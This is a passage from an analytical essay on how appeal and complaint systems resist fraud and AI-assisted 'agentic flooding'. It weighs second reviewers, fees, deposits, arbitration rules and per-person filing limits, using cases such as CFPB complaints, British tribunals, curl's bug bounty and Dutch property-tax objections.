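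| Defence | Works best against | Does little against | Sound appeals lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking documents at their source | Forged evidence | Bribed reviewers, dishonest issuers | 8 |
| A second reviewer who has not seen the argument | Pressure, rhetoric, a single bribe | Good forgeries | 10 |
| Requiring new facts for a reversal | Repetition and rhetoric | Forged evidence | 20 |
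| Auditing a sample of reversals | Reviewers who sell many reversals | One-off cheats | 0 directly, perhaps 5 through caution |

To check a document at its source, the lender contacts the employer or doctor who supposedly issued it, using contact details it found independently. If one in ten genuine issuers has closed down or doesn't reply, 8 of the 80 sound appeals that rely on new documents fail. The lender could prevent some of these failures by accepting other proof, such as bank records of wages.

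A shared register would make the check faster. Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM) created a platform where doctors can issue certificates and others can verify them, under a rule it published (CFM, 2024). Gomes (2026) reported in *Conselho briga na Justiça para que aplicativo antifraude seja obrigatório* that the council was still fighting in court in September 2026 to make the platform compulsory. Even a compulsory register can't stop a real doctor from certifying an illness that doesn't exist. Brazilian investigators accused a doctor of issuing false certificates in November 2026, as Mazzoco (2026) reported in *Falsa Moléstia*.

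The second reviewer sees the file and the documents, but not the appellant's argument or the first reviewer's conclusion. If the lender picks this reviewer at random, a cheat can't easily arrange a second bribe. The Amazon consultants would have found it much harder to get a baseless appeal past someone they had not chosen. But exceptions often need explaining, and payment records may mean little to a reviewer who doesn't know that the applicant works seasonally. If the second reviewer fails to recognize the exception in half of those cases, 10 sound appeals fail. The appellant could supply a short factual statement, but this might bring back some of the rhetoric.

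Requiring new facts is the bluntest of these defences. It stops people from rearguing the same facts, but it also blocks all 20 applicants who correctly say that the lender misread what it already had. It gives cheats another reason to forge documents, since a forged payslip counts as a new fact. It would be better to accept appeals that cite either a new fact or a specific error in the record, which would allow most of the 20 to appeal.

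If the lender applied the first three defences to every appeal, it would reject 37 of the 100 sound ones. Of the 60 corrections, 54 would pass the source check. Of the 20 exceptions, 18 would pass it and 9 would then get past the second reviewer. None of the 20 complaints about misreading would succeed. The lender can avoid many of these rejections by matching the check to the appeal, since someone whose evidence is already in the file doesn't need to supply a new document.

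Auditing happens after the decision, so it need not stop any sound appeal. It works best against corrupt reviewers because they repeat the offence. If the lender audits 5% of reversals at random, an applicant who wins one dishonestly has a 5% chance of being audited. If a reviewer sells 50 reversals, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that auditors will examine at least one, though they still have to recognise it as corrupt.

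If reviewers must justify every reversal but never a refusal, refusing is safer for them. That could lead them to turn down more sound appeals, for example an extra 5 in every 100. The lender can reduce this pressure by auditing refusals as well. Perillier (2026) reported that Brazil's social security ministry temporarily restricted access to the new version of Atestmed for 167 of its 3,560 medical examiners after finding signs that they had refused claims irregularly.

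## Mass challenges that overwhelm reviewers

It takes time to phone the doctor who signed a certificate or to have a second reviewer read the file. The more challenges people submit, the less time a reviewer has for each one.

### When it pays to file

Someone who thinks only about the money files a challenge when

p × B > c,

where p is the chance of success as she sees it, B is the value of success and c is the cost of filing. The cost includes the hours spent reading rules and collecting papers, and the stress. Suppose a refused claim is worth 1,000 and an appeal costs 60 in time and trouble. Filing pays if the chance of success is above 6%. If a chatbot explains the refusal letter and drafts the appeal, the cost might fall to 2, and filing then pays at any chance above 0.2%.

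Few individuals calculate like this, and embarrassment keeps some people from claiming money they would certainly get. Schmitz and colleagues argue that the formula still describes large groups fairly well. In Boston, for instance, an app for requesting city services led to a 33% increase in reports. The researchers add that AI can also raise the expected payoff, by making a submission more persuasive or by finding everything the claimant is entitled to.

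The formula leaves out the reviewer's time. An appeal with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 is worth 10 on average to the person sending it, so if it costs 2 to send, she will send it even if it takes a reviewer two hours to assess.

The increase in appeals depends on how many people have a chance of winning between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 people a year, of whom 1,000 have a chance above 6% and another 4,000 have a chance between 0.2% and 6%. If cheaper drafting lowers the threshold from 6% to 0.2%, the number of appeals rises from 1,000 to 5,000. With 2,000 staff hours a year, the office could spend two hours on each appeal before the increase, but only 24 minutes afterward. If the appeals also double in length, each needs four hours of work, and the reviewer still has only 24 minutes.

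Suppose 400 of the original 1,000 appeals deserve to succeed, as do 80 of the additional 4,000. Suppose also that a reviewer with two hours per appeal recognises 90% of the deserving ones, and a reviewer with 24 minutes recognises 60%. The office would correct 360 mistakes a year before the surge and 288 after it, even though the number of deserving appeals rose from 400 to 480.

### A search across 12 countries

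Schmitz and colleagues looked for real cases of what they call agentic flooding, where AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests to a government service enough to strain it substantially. Their definition of an agent includes even ordinary chatbots with web search.

A language model proposed 2,288 services to investigate in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and the courts. Further model calls gathered and criticised the evidence, and a human reviewer decided which cases to keep. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make filing easier, signs that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that connected the change with AI. Only 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. Courts and legal services had the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10).

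Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Half the cases showed both changes, so in only eight cases did submissions become more numerous without becoming longer or more complex. A cap on filings would therefore miss much of the problem, since one person can overload a reviewer with a single very long letter.

In 87% of the cases, the cause was that chatbots had made legal-sounding text easy to produce. People still did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own. But their search may have missed that kind of flooding, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter, while a tick-box form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

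The study also lists 13 factors that may predict how exposed a service is to flooding. Flooding is more likely where capable agents are widely available, the service is easy for them to use, filing used to take a lot of effort, and the potential reward is large. It does more damage where staff process free text by hand, the law requires them to answer everything, or the budget assumes that many eligible people will never claim. Court claims and tax returns look especially exposed, because they can be valuable and their complexity used to keep people away. These factors come mostly from theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested how well they predict new ones.

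The method can't establish that AI caused any of the surges. It includes a case only if a source blames AI, so it partly collects opinions about causes, and the head of an understaffed office has a reason to prefer that explanation. It also leaves out any surge that nobody connected with AI. Only 25 of the cases have yearly volume figures, and some of those figures began rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain moderate so far and think outright collapse is unlikely.

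### Credit complaints in the United States

The CFPB, the American consumer-finance regulator, forwards people's complaints to the companies concerned. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, about 1.66 million in 2023 and 6.64 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the 2025 complaints, 88% were about credit or consumer reports. The CFPB says the increases coincide with language models and AI agents that help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints.

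But the total had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) mentions other causes, including credit repair firms, social media influencers and people who complain again. The form also inflates the count, because since 2017 it has let people complain about up to four companies in one session. Someone with the same wrong entry at all three national credit agencies can therefore produce three complaints at once.

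It is hard to tell how many complaints are spurious. Companies returned about 469,800 of the 2025 complaints as suspected fraud, roughly 8% of those they received. One national credit agency accounted for more than 90% of these returns. That agency probably used the label more freely than the others, though dishonest people may have singled it out. The CFPB has found that companies apply the response categories differently.

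The three agencies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, typically a change to the person's credit report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Many of these changes may have corrected real errors, but an overloaded agency might also delete an accurate entry because checking it would cost more than deleting it. That would raise p for everyone with a bad but accurate record. The CFPB says some new businesses try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information.

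### Employment tribunals in Britain

British employment tribunals received 50,000 claims from individuals in the year to March 2026 and closed 26,000, according to Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026). Thorntons' *Latest Employment Tribunal Statistics* reports that new claims rose 39% from the year before and closures fell 12%, so the previous year's figures were about 36,000 and 29,500. The gap between claims received and closed grew from about 6,500 to 24,000. About four-fifths of that growth came from new claims and the rest from fewer closures.

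Longer claims and a shortage of judges may both have slowed the work. The tribunals wanted to recruit 36 judges but recruited 25.5, according to didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026).

The latest quarter looks similar. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 14,000 new individual claims between April and June, up 28% on a year earlier, and 6,100 closures. It puts the backlog at 70,000, though this may be about 3% too high. At 6,100 closures a quarter, the tribunals would need almost three years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another claim.

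The presidents of the employment tribunals think AI is probably making claims more complex and inflating estimates of loss. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports this from meeting minutes, but also quotes the employment lawyer Danielle Parsons, who says the delays pre-date widespread use of generative AI. In *Employment Tribunals Under Strain* (2026), the law firm Herrington Carmichael expects claims to keep rising as new employment rights take effect and workers learn about them.

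Some of the growth also appears before anyone drafts a claim. Workers normally have to contact the conciliation service Acas before going to a tribunal, and individual cases there rose 40% between July 2023 and September 2025, according to Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*. Notifying Acas takes far less writing than a tribunal claim, so easier drafting probably matters less at that stage, though chatbots may still have told workers that they had a case.

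The evidence that AI is responsible is stronger for interim relief, an urgent order that can keep a dismissed worker's pay coming until the full hearing. Mondaq's *The rising trend of interim relief applications* reports that tribunals used to receive about 20 applications a year across Great Britain, and that many offices now receive about that many each month. A shortage of judges can't explain this rise in applications. The remedy is valuable but was once obscure, and a chatbot can point it out to someone who has just lost a job.

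These applications go ahead of claims already in the queue, and most fail, according to Freeths' *Employment Tribunal statistics*. Tribunals now limit each hearing to three hours by default, including reading time and the decision. Even with three-hour hearings, a hundredfold rise from 20 applications a year to 2,000 would take 6,000 hours of judges' time annually.

### Courts and regulators elsewhere

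American federal courts offer better evidence on timing. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT, people without lawyers made 11.3% of these filings, and that share was almost flat. Since then it has averaged 16.9% and climbed by about three percentage points a year. The rise remains after adjusting for district, case type and the pandemic. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found nearly the same increase in a larger set of records. But total filings grew by only 2.9%, because lawyers filed slightly fewer cases.

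Cohen-Sasson also tested for AI drafting in two categories, civil rights and other statutory cases. After correcting for false positives, the test flagged 13.9% of complaints written without a court template. Across all categories, filings by people without lawyers rose by more than half, so the additional filings make up about a third of the current total. Since that share is much larger than 13.9%, either the test misses a lot of AI help, such as advice on whether to sue, or other causes are also bringing people to court. Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the increase.

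Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues report that some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. A change in benefit rules or a harsher approach to claims could also bring more lawsuits, but would not explain letters this long. Claimants have become more likely to contest refusals when a lot of money is at stake, as the filing formula predicts, though there is no evidence that they win more often.

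Complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission have surged as people use AI to compile them, according to Brennan's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). Greater awareness of privacy rights could also increase the number of complaints, but the commissioners' request that people "submit something short and to the point" suggests that length is a problem too. Public bodies in Britain also object to the length of what they receive. Some letters cite irrelevant or invented sources, according to TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*, and a caseworker has to look up each source before dismissing it.

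### Honest demand and hostile campaigns

A surge in appeals may consist largely of people who should have appealed years ago. In the filing formula, p is the claimant's own estimate of her chance of winning. If she thinks it is 5% when it is actually 60%, a claim for 1,000 seems worth only 50 to her, so she won't file if filing costs 60 but will if it costs 2.

Many such people may be among those appealing benefit decisions in Britain. The Ministry of Justice counted 46,000 new appeals between April and June 2026, up 55% on a year earlier. Claimants won 60% of the cases decided at a hearing, the same share as before. If the new appeals were mostly meritless, that share should fall, but it's too early to tell. The average case closed that quarter was 37 weeks old, so many of the recent appeals have yet to reach a hearing. Appeals over Disability Living Allowance nearly tripled, while those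 over Universal Credit rose by 48%, which suggests that easier drafting isn't the only cause of the growth.

Help with filing a case doesn't necessarily improve a person's chances of winning it. Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people without lawyers still very rarely win in American federal courts.

Schmitz and colleagues found a few hostile campaigns, including mass freedom-of-information requests and mass challenges to American voter rolls. A voter-roll challenge asks officials to check or remove somebody's registration. The organisers may not care whether any particular challenge succeeds, because they can gain from tying up the election office or forcing voters to defend their registrations. For them, B includes the disruption, so they get part of what they wanted even if officials reject every weak challenge on its merits.

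The rules on who may file affect how badly mass challenges can overwhelm reviewers. If people can appeal only their own refusals, an office that refuses 10,000 people can receive at most 10,000 first appeals. No such limit applies to a person who may challenge thousands of strangers or request any number of documents. An office that wants to tell the two kinds of surge apart could start by checking whether each filer has a decision of their own at stake. Checking whether a chatbot wrote the text is much less informative, since honest people use chatbots too.

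### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

Software projects receive similar challenges in the form of security reports. A researcher who reports a flaw disputes the assumption that the code is safe, and a volunteer has to decide whether the researcher is right. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for reports of real flaws. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 after a stream of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. By his account, fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability.

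At that rate, volunteers have to work through at least 20 reports to find one flaw, and they can't skim them, because a plausible false report looks much like a true one. Stopping the payments lowers B. This discourages speculative reports sent for money, while anyone who wants the software fixed can still report a flaw. It also means that skilled researchers now have to work for nothing or look elsewhere.

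Most offices that hear appeals can't discourage weak ones by removing the reward. A person appealing the refusal of a benefit wants the benefit, and the office can't stop paying it just to reduce appeals. It has to make filing harder or more expensive, or find a faster way to read the appeals.

### Using AI to sort the appeals

Most of the government AI tools that Schmitz and colleagues found handle only one step of the work. Software with a larger role could sort the appeals and select which ones a person reads.

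The office with 5,000 appeals and 2,000 staff hours shows why screening appeals with software is attractive. Suppose the software selects 1,000 appeals for a full two-hour review, including 80% of the 480 sound ones, and rejects the other 4,000. Reviewers again recognise 90% of the sound appeals they see.

| How the office handles 5,000 appeals | Time for each appeal read | Sound appeals granted in the first year, out of 480 |
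|---|---|---|
| Reads all of them quickly | 24 minutes | 288 |
| Reads them fully in random order until time runs out | 2 hours | 86 |
| Reads fully the 1,000 that software selects | 2 hours | 346 |

On these invented figures, sorting does nearly as well as the office did before the surge. But 96 people with sound appeals never get a human reader, whereas in the random queue they would still be waiting for one. Each of them can challenge the software's decision, if the office allows it, but that creates another appeal for someone to read.

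The office may not notice these mistakes. Only 2.4% of the rejected appeals are sound, so if staff check 50 rejected appeals at random, there is a 30% chance that they find no errors. They would need to check several hundred to get a reasonable estimate of the error rate, which would leave less time for other appeals.

Credit agencies' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, which catches template letters from credit repair firms. It can also catch complaints that consumers draft with ChatGPT, because two strangers with the same genuine problem may receive nearly the same sentences from a chatbot. The CFPB has acknowledged this difficulty, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

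Filtering out complaints that appear AI-drafted would be a poor substitute for reading them. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints flagged as AI-drafted and 53.6% of the others, a difference far too small to justify rejecting a complaint unread. First-time filers were also overrepresented among the flagged complaints, so a filter would disproportionately affect people with the least experience of court.

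Replies can be mechanical too. The CFPB found that the credit agencies sent different people identical or nearly identical answers, some of them more than 1,000 times. A standard answer may be correct, but an honest complainant can't tell from it whether anyone looked at her file, so she has a reason to complain again. In the most recent months of the CFPB's data, which end in mid-2025, all three agencies took more than 50 days on average to respond.

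It would be safer to let software grant appeals but not refuse them. If a clerk has recorded 6 months in a job instead of 10 and the employer confirms the longer period, software can correct the file in seconds, which leaves the reviewer more time for other appeals. The office then bears the consequences of the software's mistakes. The office would still have to confirm documents with whoever issued them, because forgers would soon learn which appeals succeed without human review.

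## Fees, deposits and limits on filing

An office that receives more filings than it can read may try to reduce them by charging a fee, requiring a deposit that people lose if they are wrong, or limiting how often they may file. These are forms of friction, meaning the money, time or effort that a procedure requires of the person filing. Governments can add friction quickly, and had already done so in 14 of the 84 cases of AI-related strain that Schmitz and colleagues collected. But friction also stops some people with good cases from filing.

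### A fee compared with a deposit

A charge changes the filing formula from the previous section, p × B > c (chance times value against cost). If the office adds a fee F and keeps it whatever happens, an appellant files when

p × B > c + F.

If it takes a deposit D and returns it to successful appellants, she loses the money only when she fails. She then files when p × B > c + (1 − p) × D, which is the same as

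p > (c + D)/(B + D).

Suppose a refused benefit is worth 1,000 and a chatbot has cut the cost of appealing to 2. A fee of 100 deters anyone whose chance of winning is below 102/1,000, or 10.2%. A deposit of 100, refunded if the appeal succeeds, deters anyone whose chance is below 102/1,100, or 9.3%. The two deter almost the same people, but the deposit costs claimants with strong cases much less. A claimant with an 80% chance pays 100 under the fee but loses only 20 on average under the deposit. If the office raised the deposit to about 111, it would deter the same people as the fee, and she would still lose only about 22 on average.

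| Chance of success | Value of the claim | Average gain from filing with a fee of 100 | Average gain with a deposit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 698 | 778 |
| 5% | 1,000 | −52 | −47 |
| 80% | 100 | −22 | 58 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 398 | 399 |

The main danger of a flat fee is that it makes a strong claim for a small sum not worth bringing (third row). Neither design stops a hopeless claim for a large sum (last row).

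Easier drafting reduces the time and trouble of an appeal, but not the fee. When an appeal took time and trouble equivalent to 60 in money, people needed a 6% chance of success to make it worthwhile. If easier drafting cuts that burden to 2, a fee of 58 would restore the 6% threshold. But the fee would deter people who are short of money, whereas the time and trouble mainly deterred people who struggle with forms.

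The formula also assumes that everyone can afford the deposit. British benefit appeals often take most of a year, so a claimant with no income would have to go without her 100 for that long. If she doesn't have 100 to begin with, she can't appeal, even with an 80% chance of getting the deposit back.

People also don't know their own chances, and someone who underrates a strong case will not appeal under either design. Even a claimant who judges her case perfectly can lose the deposit if the reviewer makes a mistake. If hurried reviewers recognise only 60% of sound appeals, a deposit of 100 costs a deserving appellant 40 on average. An office that keeps forfeited deposits also earns money from its own mistakes, so that money should go elsewhere.

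A small deposit may not deter attackers. The Amazon consultants who discussed a $6,000 bribe to reinstate one seller would have readily paid a $100 deposit. Deposits work better against high-volume campaigns, since filing 3,000 challenges at $100 each would require $300,000 up front.

In British employment tribunals, a judge who thinks an argument has little reasonable prospect of success can require the claimant to pay a deposit of up to £1,000 to continue with it. The judge must first ask what the claimant can afford. This spares people with good cases, but a judge has to read the claim before deciding, and overloaded tribunals lack the time.

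### Employment tribunal fees in Britain

Until July 2013, British workers could bring employment claims for free. The government then introduced fees totalling £390 for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for the rest, including unfair dismissal and discrimination. It wanted to move some of the cost from taxpayers to users, deter weak claims and encourage early settlement. In 2017 the trade union UNISON persuaded the Supreme Court to strike the fees down. The judgment, published in Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017), contains most of the evidence on the fees' effects.

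Claims fell by 66–70% after the fees came in and stayed down. The government's review estimated that the improving economy alone would have cut individual claims by only about 8%. Officials had badly underestimated the effect of fees. They had assumed that each £100 would reduce demand by 1–5%, which implies a fall of at most 20% for a claim with £390 in fees.

After the fees were introduced, a smaller share of claims succeeded. The share should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead.

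The fees did change how much the claims were worth. Before them, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000. By 2015/16 only 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760. The fee formula predicts this. Ignoring other costs, paying a £1,200 fee to pursue a £2,000 claim makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 60%, so the fee shut out even fairly strong small claims. For a £13,760 claim a 9% chance is enough, so fairly weak large claims could still go ahead.

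Tribunals would normally order a losing employer to repay the fees, but this was worth much less to workers than a refundable deposit held by the tribunal, because employers often didn't pay. An earlier government study had found that even after enforcement, 49% of successful claimants received their whole award and 35% received nothing. The Court used the example of a £390 fee for a £500 claim. If repayment were certain, a worker would need a 44% chance of winning to make the claim worthwhile (390/890). If only half of winners collected the award and the fee, and the rest collected nothing, she would need an 88% chance.

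Fee waivers reached far fewer poorer claimants than the government expected. It had estimated that at least 24% of claimants would have their fees waived in full and another 53% in part. By 2016, about 29% were getting a full or partial waiver. Savings of £3,000 ruled out any help, and a partner's savings usually counted too. Redundancy pay also counted, so it could disqualify people from help with the fee for challenging the loss of their job. Officials could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but did so 31 times in a year with 86,130 individual claims.

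The Court held the fees unlawful because the Lord Chancellor's power to set fees, granted by Parliament, did not allow him to prevent people from reaching a tribunal. UNISON needed to show only a real risk that the fees would do this, without producing a worker they had stopped. The Court said that fees have to be affordable in practice, and they are not if a family on a low or middle income must give up ordinary spending for months to pay them. It added that even an affordable fee can block access if it makes a claim pointless, as in the £500 example.

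The government also failed to show that lower fees would have served its aims less well. It had expected fees to cover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but they covered 13% after waivers. It had assumed that a claim benefits only the claimant, though other workers benefit from the rulings and from employers knowing they might be sued.

Fees can still be lawful. The Court compared the tribunals with the county courts, where fees for small claims rose with the amount claimed, starting at £50 for online claims of up to £300. In 2024 the government consulted on a flat £55 tribunal fee. Even with no refund, that fee would be worth paying on a £500 claim with more than an 11% chance of winning. Ministers ruled it out in October 2025 after unions objected, according to HR Grapevine's *'A basic right'* (2025).

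### Charging the professionals

A charge is better suited to people who file for a living, because they can judge how strong a case is, spread losses over many clients and usually afford to pay. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers, settles complaints against banks and insurers. Since April 2025 it has charged professional representatives, such as claims management companies, £250 for each case after the first ten in a year. In the first year of the charge, they got £175 back if the complaint succeeded, so the charge combined a £75 fee with a £175 deposit.

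The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* reports that represented cases fell from 85,230 to 7,117 in a year. The share of these cases that succeeded rose from 25% to 37%, and the share that representatives abandoned fell from 19% to 1%. Complaints sent directly by consumers rose by 14%. The ombudsman concludes that quality has improved and access has not suffered.

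The second conclusion is doubtful. Successful represented complaints fell from roughly 13,000 to 2,000, counting only cases that reached a decision and assuming that those still open will end like the others. Consumers without a representative sent in more complaints, but their success rate fell from 35% to 30%, so the number that succeeded probably fell slightly too. Banks may have settled some of the missing cases earlier, though representatives gave mixed reports about that. These estimates are rough, because the success rates cover only nine months and 38% of the represented cases were still open. The figures also leave out motor finance. A new form that required representatives to supply evidence at the start may explain part of the improvement.

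Representatives told the ombudsman that they had become more cautious and often dropped low-value cases. A representative that takes 30% of any compensation would need a 53% chance of success to break even on a £1,000 complaint, but only a 15% chance on a £5,000 complaint. So even this charge discourages low-value complaints as well as weak ones. Representatives also complained about having to pay upfront, and since April 2026 most have paid only when a case closes.

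The Netherlands reduced the reward for filing objections to home valuations. Dutch municipalities value every home each year for tax, and owners can object. No-cure-no-pay firms offered to object for owners at no charge, and when they won, the municipality paid them a cost award. Filing could therefore be worthwhile for a firm even when the tax saving was too small to interest the owner. The Waarderingskamer, which supervises the valuations, reported in *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ 2024* (2024) that only 21.3% of these firms' objections about homes succeeded in 2023, compared with 41.8% of other objections about homes.

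A new law cut the awards from January 2024. Its start was uncertain because the Supreme Court ruled in July on a lower rate for awards at the objection stage, as *Het was een fijn gesprek, maar uw bezwaar is helaas te laat* (2025) recounts. The Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026) shows what followed.

| Year | Homes, objections by no-cure-no-pay firms | Homes, all other objections | Average rise in home values |
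|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 305,000 | 380,000 | 17.0% |
| 2024 | 188,000 | 167,000 | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 154,000 | 132,000 | 5.4% |
| 2026 (early count) | 36,000 | 184,000 | 10.6% |

The fall in 2024 is weak evidence for the reform, because other objections fell even faster in a year when values barely rose. The 2026 figures are much stronger evidence, because the firms nearly disappeared even though values rose by more than 10% and other people objected more often. Total cost awards fell from €41.0 million in 2023 to €14.5 million in 2025.

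There is no sign that the firms became choosier before they left. In November 2025 members of the Waarderingskamer (2025) discussed a study in which fewer than 20% of no-cure-no-pay objections had led to a lower valuation. Cutting the award reduced both good and bad objections. At the 2023 success rate, the firms had been winning about 65,000 corrections a year. The supervisor thinks owners are still well protected, because they can object themselves and many municipalities fix mistakes informally. From 2027, municipalities must also check the details of a home with its owner before valuing it. This could make many objections unnecessary, because more than half of the firms' successful objections had depended on details in the file.

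Neither reform does much about AI agents that work directly for consumers. A homeowner who drafts an objection with a chatbot doesn't need a cost award, and the ombudsman doesn't charge consumers for using its service.

### Fees for information and refusals for abuse

Schmitz and colleagues report that Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests because of a wave of AI-generated ones. Fees are poorly suited to information requests. A journalist who uncovers a faulty benefits algorithm may gain little herself, so a fee could deter her even though thousands of claimants would gain a lot. A fee also won't stop a well-funded campaign that wants to tie up an agency.

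An office can keep filing free and still refuse abusive requests. British authorities may refuse information requests that would cost too much to answer, or that are vexatious or repeated. Under the regulator's guidance, authorities assess a request's burden, motive and value, not whether a machine wrote it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*.

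The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a credit agency stop investigating a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, for instance because the consumer has not sent enough information. The agency must tell the consumer within five business days, give its reasons and say what information it needs. This notice is the rule's main strength, because it lets an honest consumer supply what is missing. But the agency itself decides which disputes are frivolous, and it saves money each time it dismisses one. AI also makes baseless disputes harder to screen out, because a chatbot can fill them with plausible detail.

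The European Union puts the burden of proof on the organisation that refuses a request for personal data. A man in Austria signed up for a newsletter from Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and thirteen days later asked what data it held on him. The optician refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 in compensation.

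 The optician refused, pointing to reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an organisation may refuse even a person's first request for access to his data as abusive. The organisation must show that he made the request to create the conditions for a compensation claim, not to learn how his data was used and check that the use was lawful. A public record of many similar requests and claims can count as evidence. The Court left the German court to decide whether the man in this case had acted abusively. *When access requests become abusive*, by lawyers at datenschutz notizen, calls the threshold strict and expects organisations to find it hard to meet.

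The ruling also limits what an abuser can win, because claimants must prove that they suffered real damage and get nothing if their own conduct was its main cause. This may do more to deter abuse than the power to refuse requests, since each company sees only one request and may never learn about the others. An AI agent could subscribe to a thousand newsletters in an afternoon, but it could not easily produce real damage in each case.

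### Mass arbitration

Some procedures make the target of a complaint pay the fees. Many American companies require customers and workers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator and give up the right to sue as a group. To make this look fair, the companies usually agree to pay most of the fees. This cost them little for years because few people filed, but then law firms began filing thousands of claims at once.

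In 2020 a federal judge in California ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers individually. The filing fees, about $1,900 per courier, came to over $9 million before any arbitrator had looked at a claim. Uber faced a bill of about $91 million for some 31,000 claims, and in 2022 a New York appeals court refused to block it.

Here the fee puts pressure on the company rather than the claimant. Suppose a customer has a 5% chance of winning $200. The claim is worth $10 on average, but with $1,900 in fees, the company would save money by settling for anything up to $1,910, even ignoring the cost of its own lawyers. A law firm can therefore profit from weak claims if it has enough of them. But strong $200 claims, which almost nobody brought under the old arrangement, also become worth bringing. The design rewards whoever can sign up the most people, which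 AI makes easier, regardless of the merit of their claims or their wealth.

The American Arbitration Association has since introduced a flat initial fee for mass filings and moved the charge for each case to a later stage. This leaves time to weed out invented claimants before the larger fees are due. The ombudsman had a milder version of the same problem because it charges banks for each case. It estimates that banks saved more than £17 million when abandoned and withdrawn cases fell by almost 27,000.

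### Challenges that people keep when they are right

The right to make further challenges can serve as a deposit in place of money. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's calls of balls and strikes. Each team starts a game with two challenges. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may use one, immediately and without help from the bench, and a camera system then decides the call. The team loses the challenge only if the umpire was right.

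If V is what an unused challenge is worth to the team and B is the value of reversing the call, a player should challenge when

p > V/(B + V).

This is the deposit formula with no filing cost. Rich teams get no advantage from it, because they cannot buy more challenges.

The rule gives accurate challengers many more attempts than inaccurate ones. A team that is right with probability p makes an average of 2/(1 − p) challenges before it has none left, if the game lasts long enough. That is 10 for a team that is right 80% of the time, 4 at 50%, and about 2 at 5%. In a trial during spring training in 2025, players made about four challenges per game and won 52% of them. Even experts with a close view are often wrong about their own case. Catchers, who have the best view of the pitch, won 56% of their challenges, batters 50% and pitchers 41%.

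Baseball has advantages that a benefits office lacks. Its cameras give a result within seconds and are almost always right, whereas benefits reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers recognise 60% of sound appeals, a claimant who is allowed two failed appeals will use them up after five appeals on average, even if she files only sound ones. A claimant may also meet only one or two refusals in her life, so she gains little from saving a challenge, and losing her last one could leave a later mistake uncorrected.

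The method suits people who file often. An office could allow each representative 50 open appeals at a time, return a place after every success, and withhold it for six months after a failure. Skilled representatives could then file far more than careless ones. Representatives might turn away clients with difficult but deserving cases, so clients would need to keep their own right to file. AI agents can get around the limit only by appearing as more people, because writing faster doesn't raise it.

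### Limits per person

Any limit on filings depends on knowing who is filing. Otherwise, an agent that has used up its allowance can open another account. CAPTCHAs no longer help much, since software can now solve them. Schmitz and colleagues describe a case in which Japanese authorities blocked comments by IP address. Blocking an address can shut out a whole office that shares it, and an attacker can avoid the block by using many addresses.

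One recommendation is to build digital identity into the most exposed services, so that software can enforce a limit per person. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though its quality varies widely. A limit is most useful where anyone may file any number of times, as with information requests or challenges to other people's voter registrations. If each person may file three requests a year, a campaign that wants to file 3,000 in a year needs 1,000 real people. It may recruit them or pay to use their identities, but that takes more organising than writing a script.

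Limits on the number of filings help much less where people can appeal only their own refusals, since that rule already caps appeals. They also don't shorten submissions, so an office would need a separate limit on length. An honest person with a complicated case needs some way to ask for more space.

Identity checks filter people by whether they have identity papers rather than by merit or wealth, though poor people are more likely to lack papers. Requiring people to appear in person stops agents completely for now, but it also stops people who are ill, live far away or can't leave work. An office can exclude fewer of them by letting a library, advice centre or relative vouch for someone. Digital identity can also make filing easier for honest people, because once the office knows who is appealing, it can fill in the form from its own records. The person appealing may then spot a mistake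 in those records.

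## Coordinated mass reporting against automated moderation

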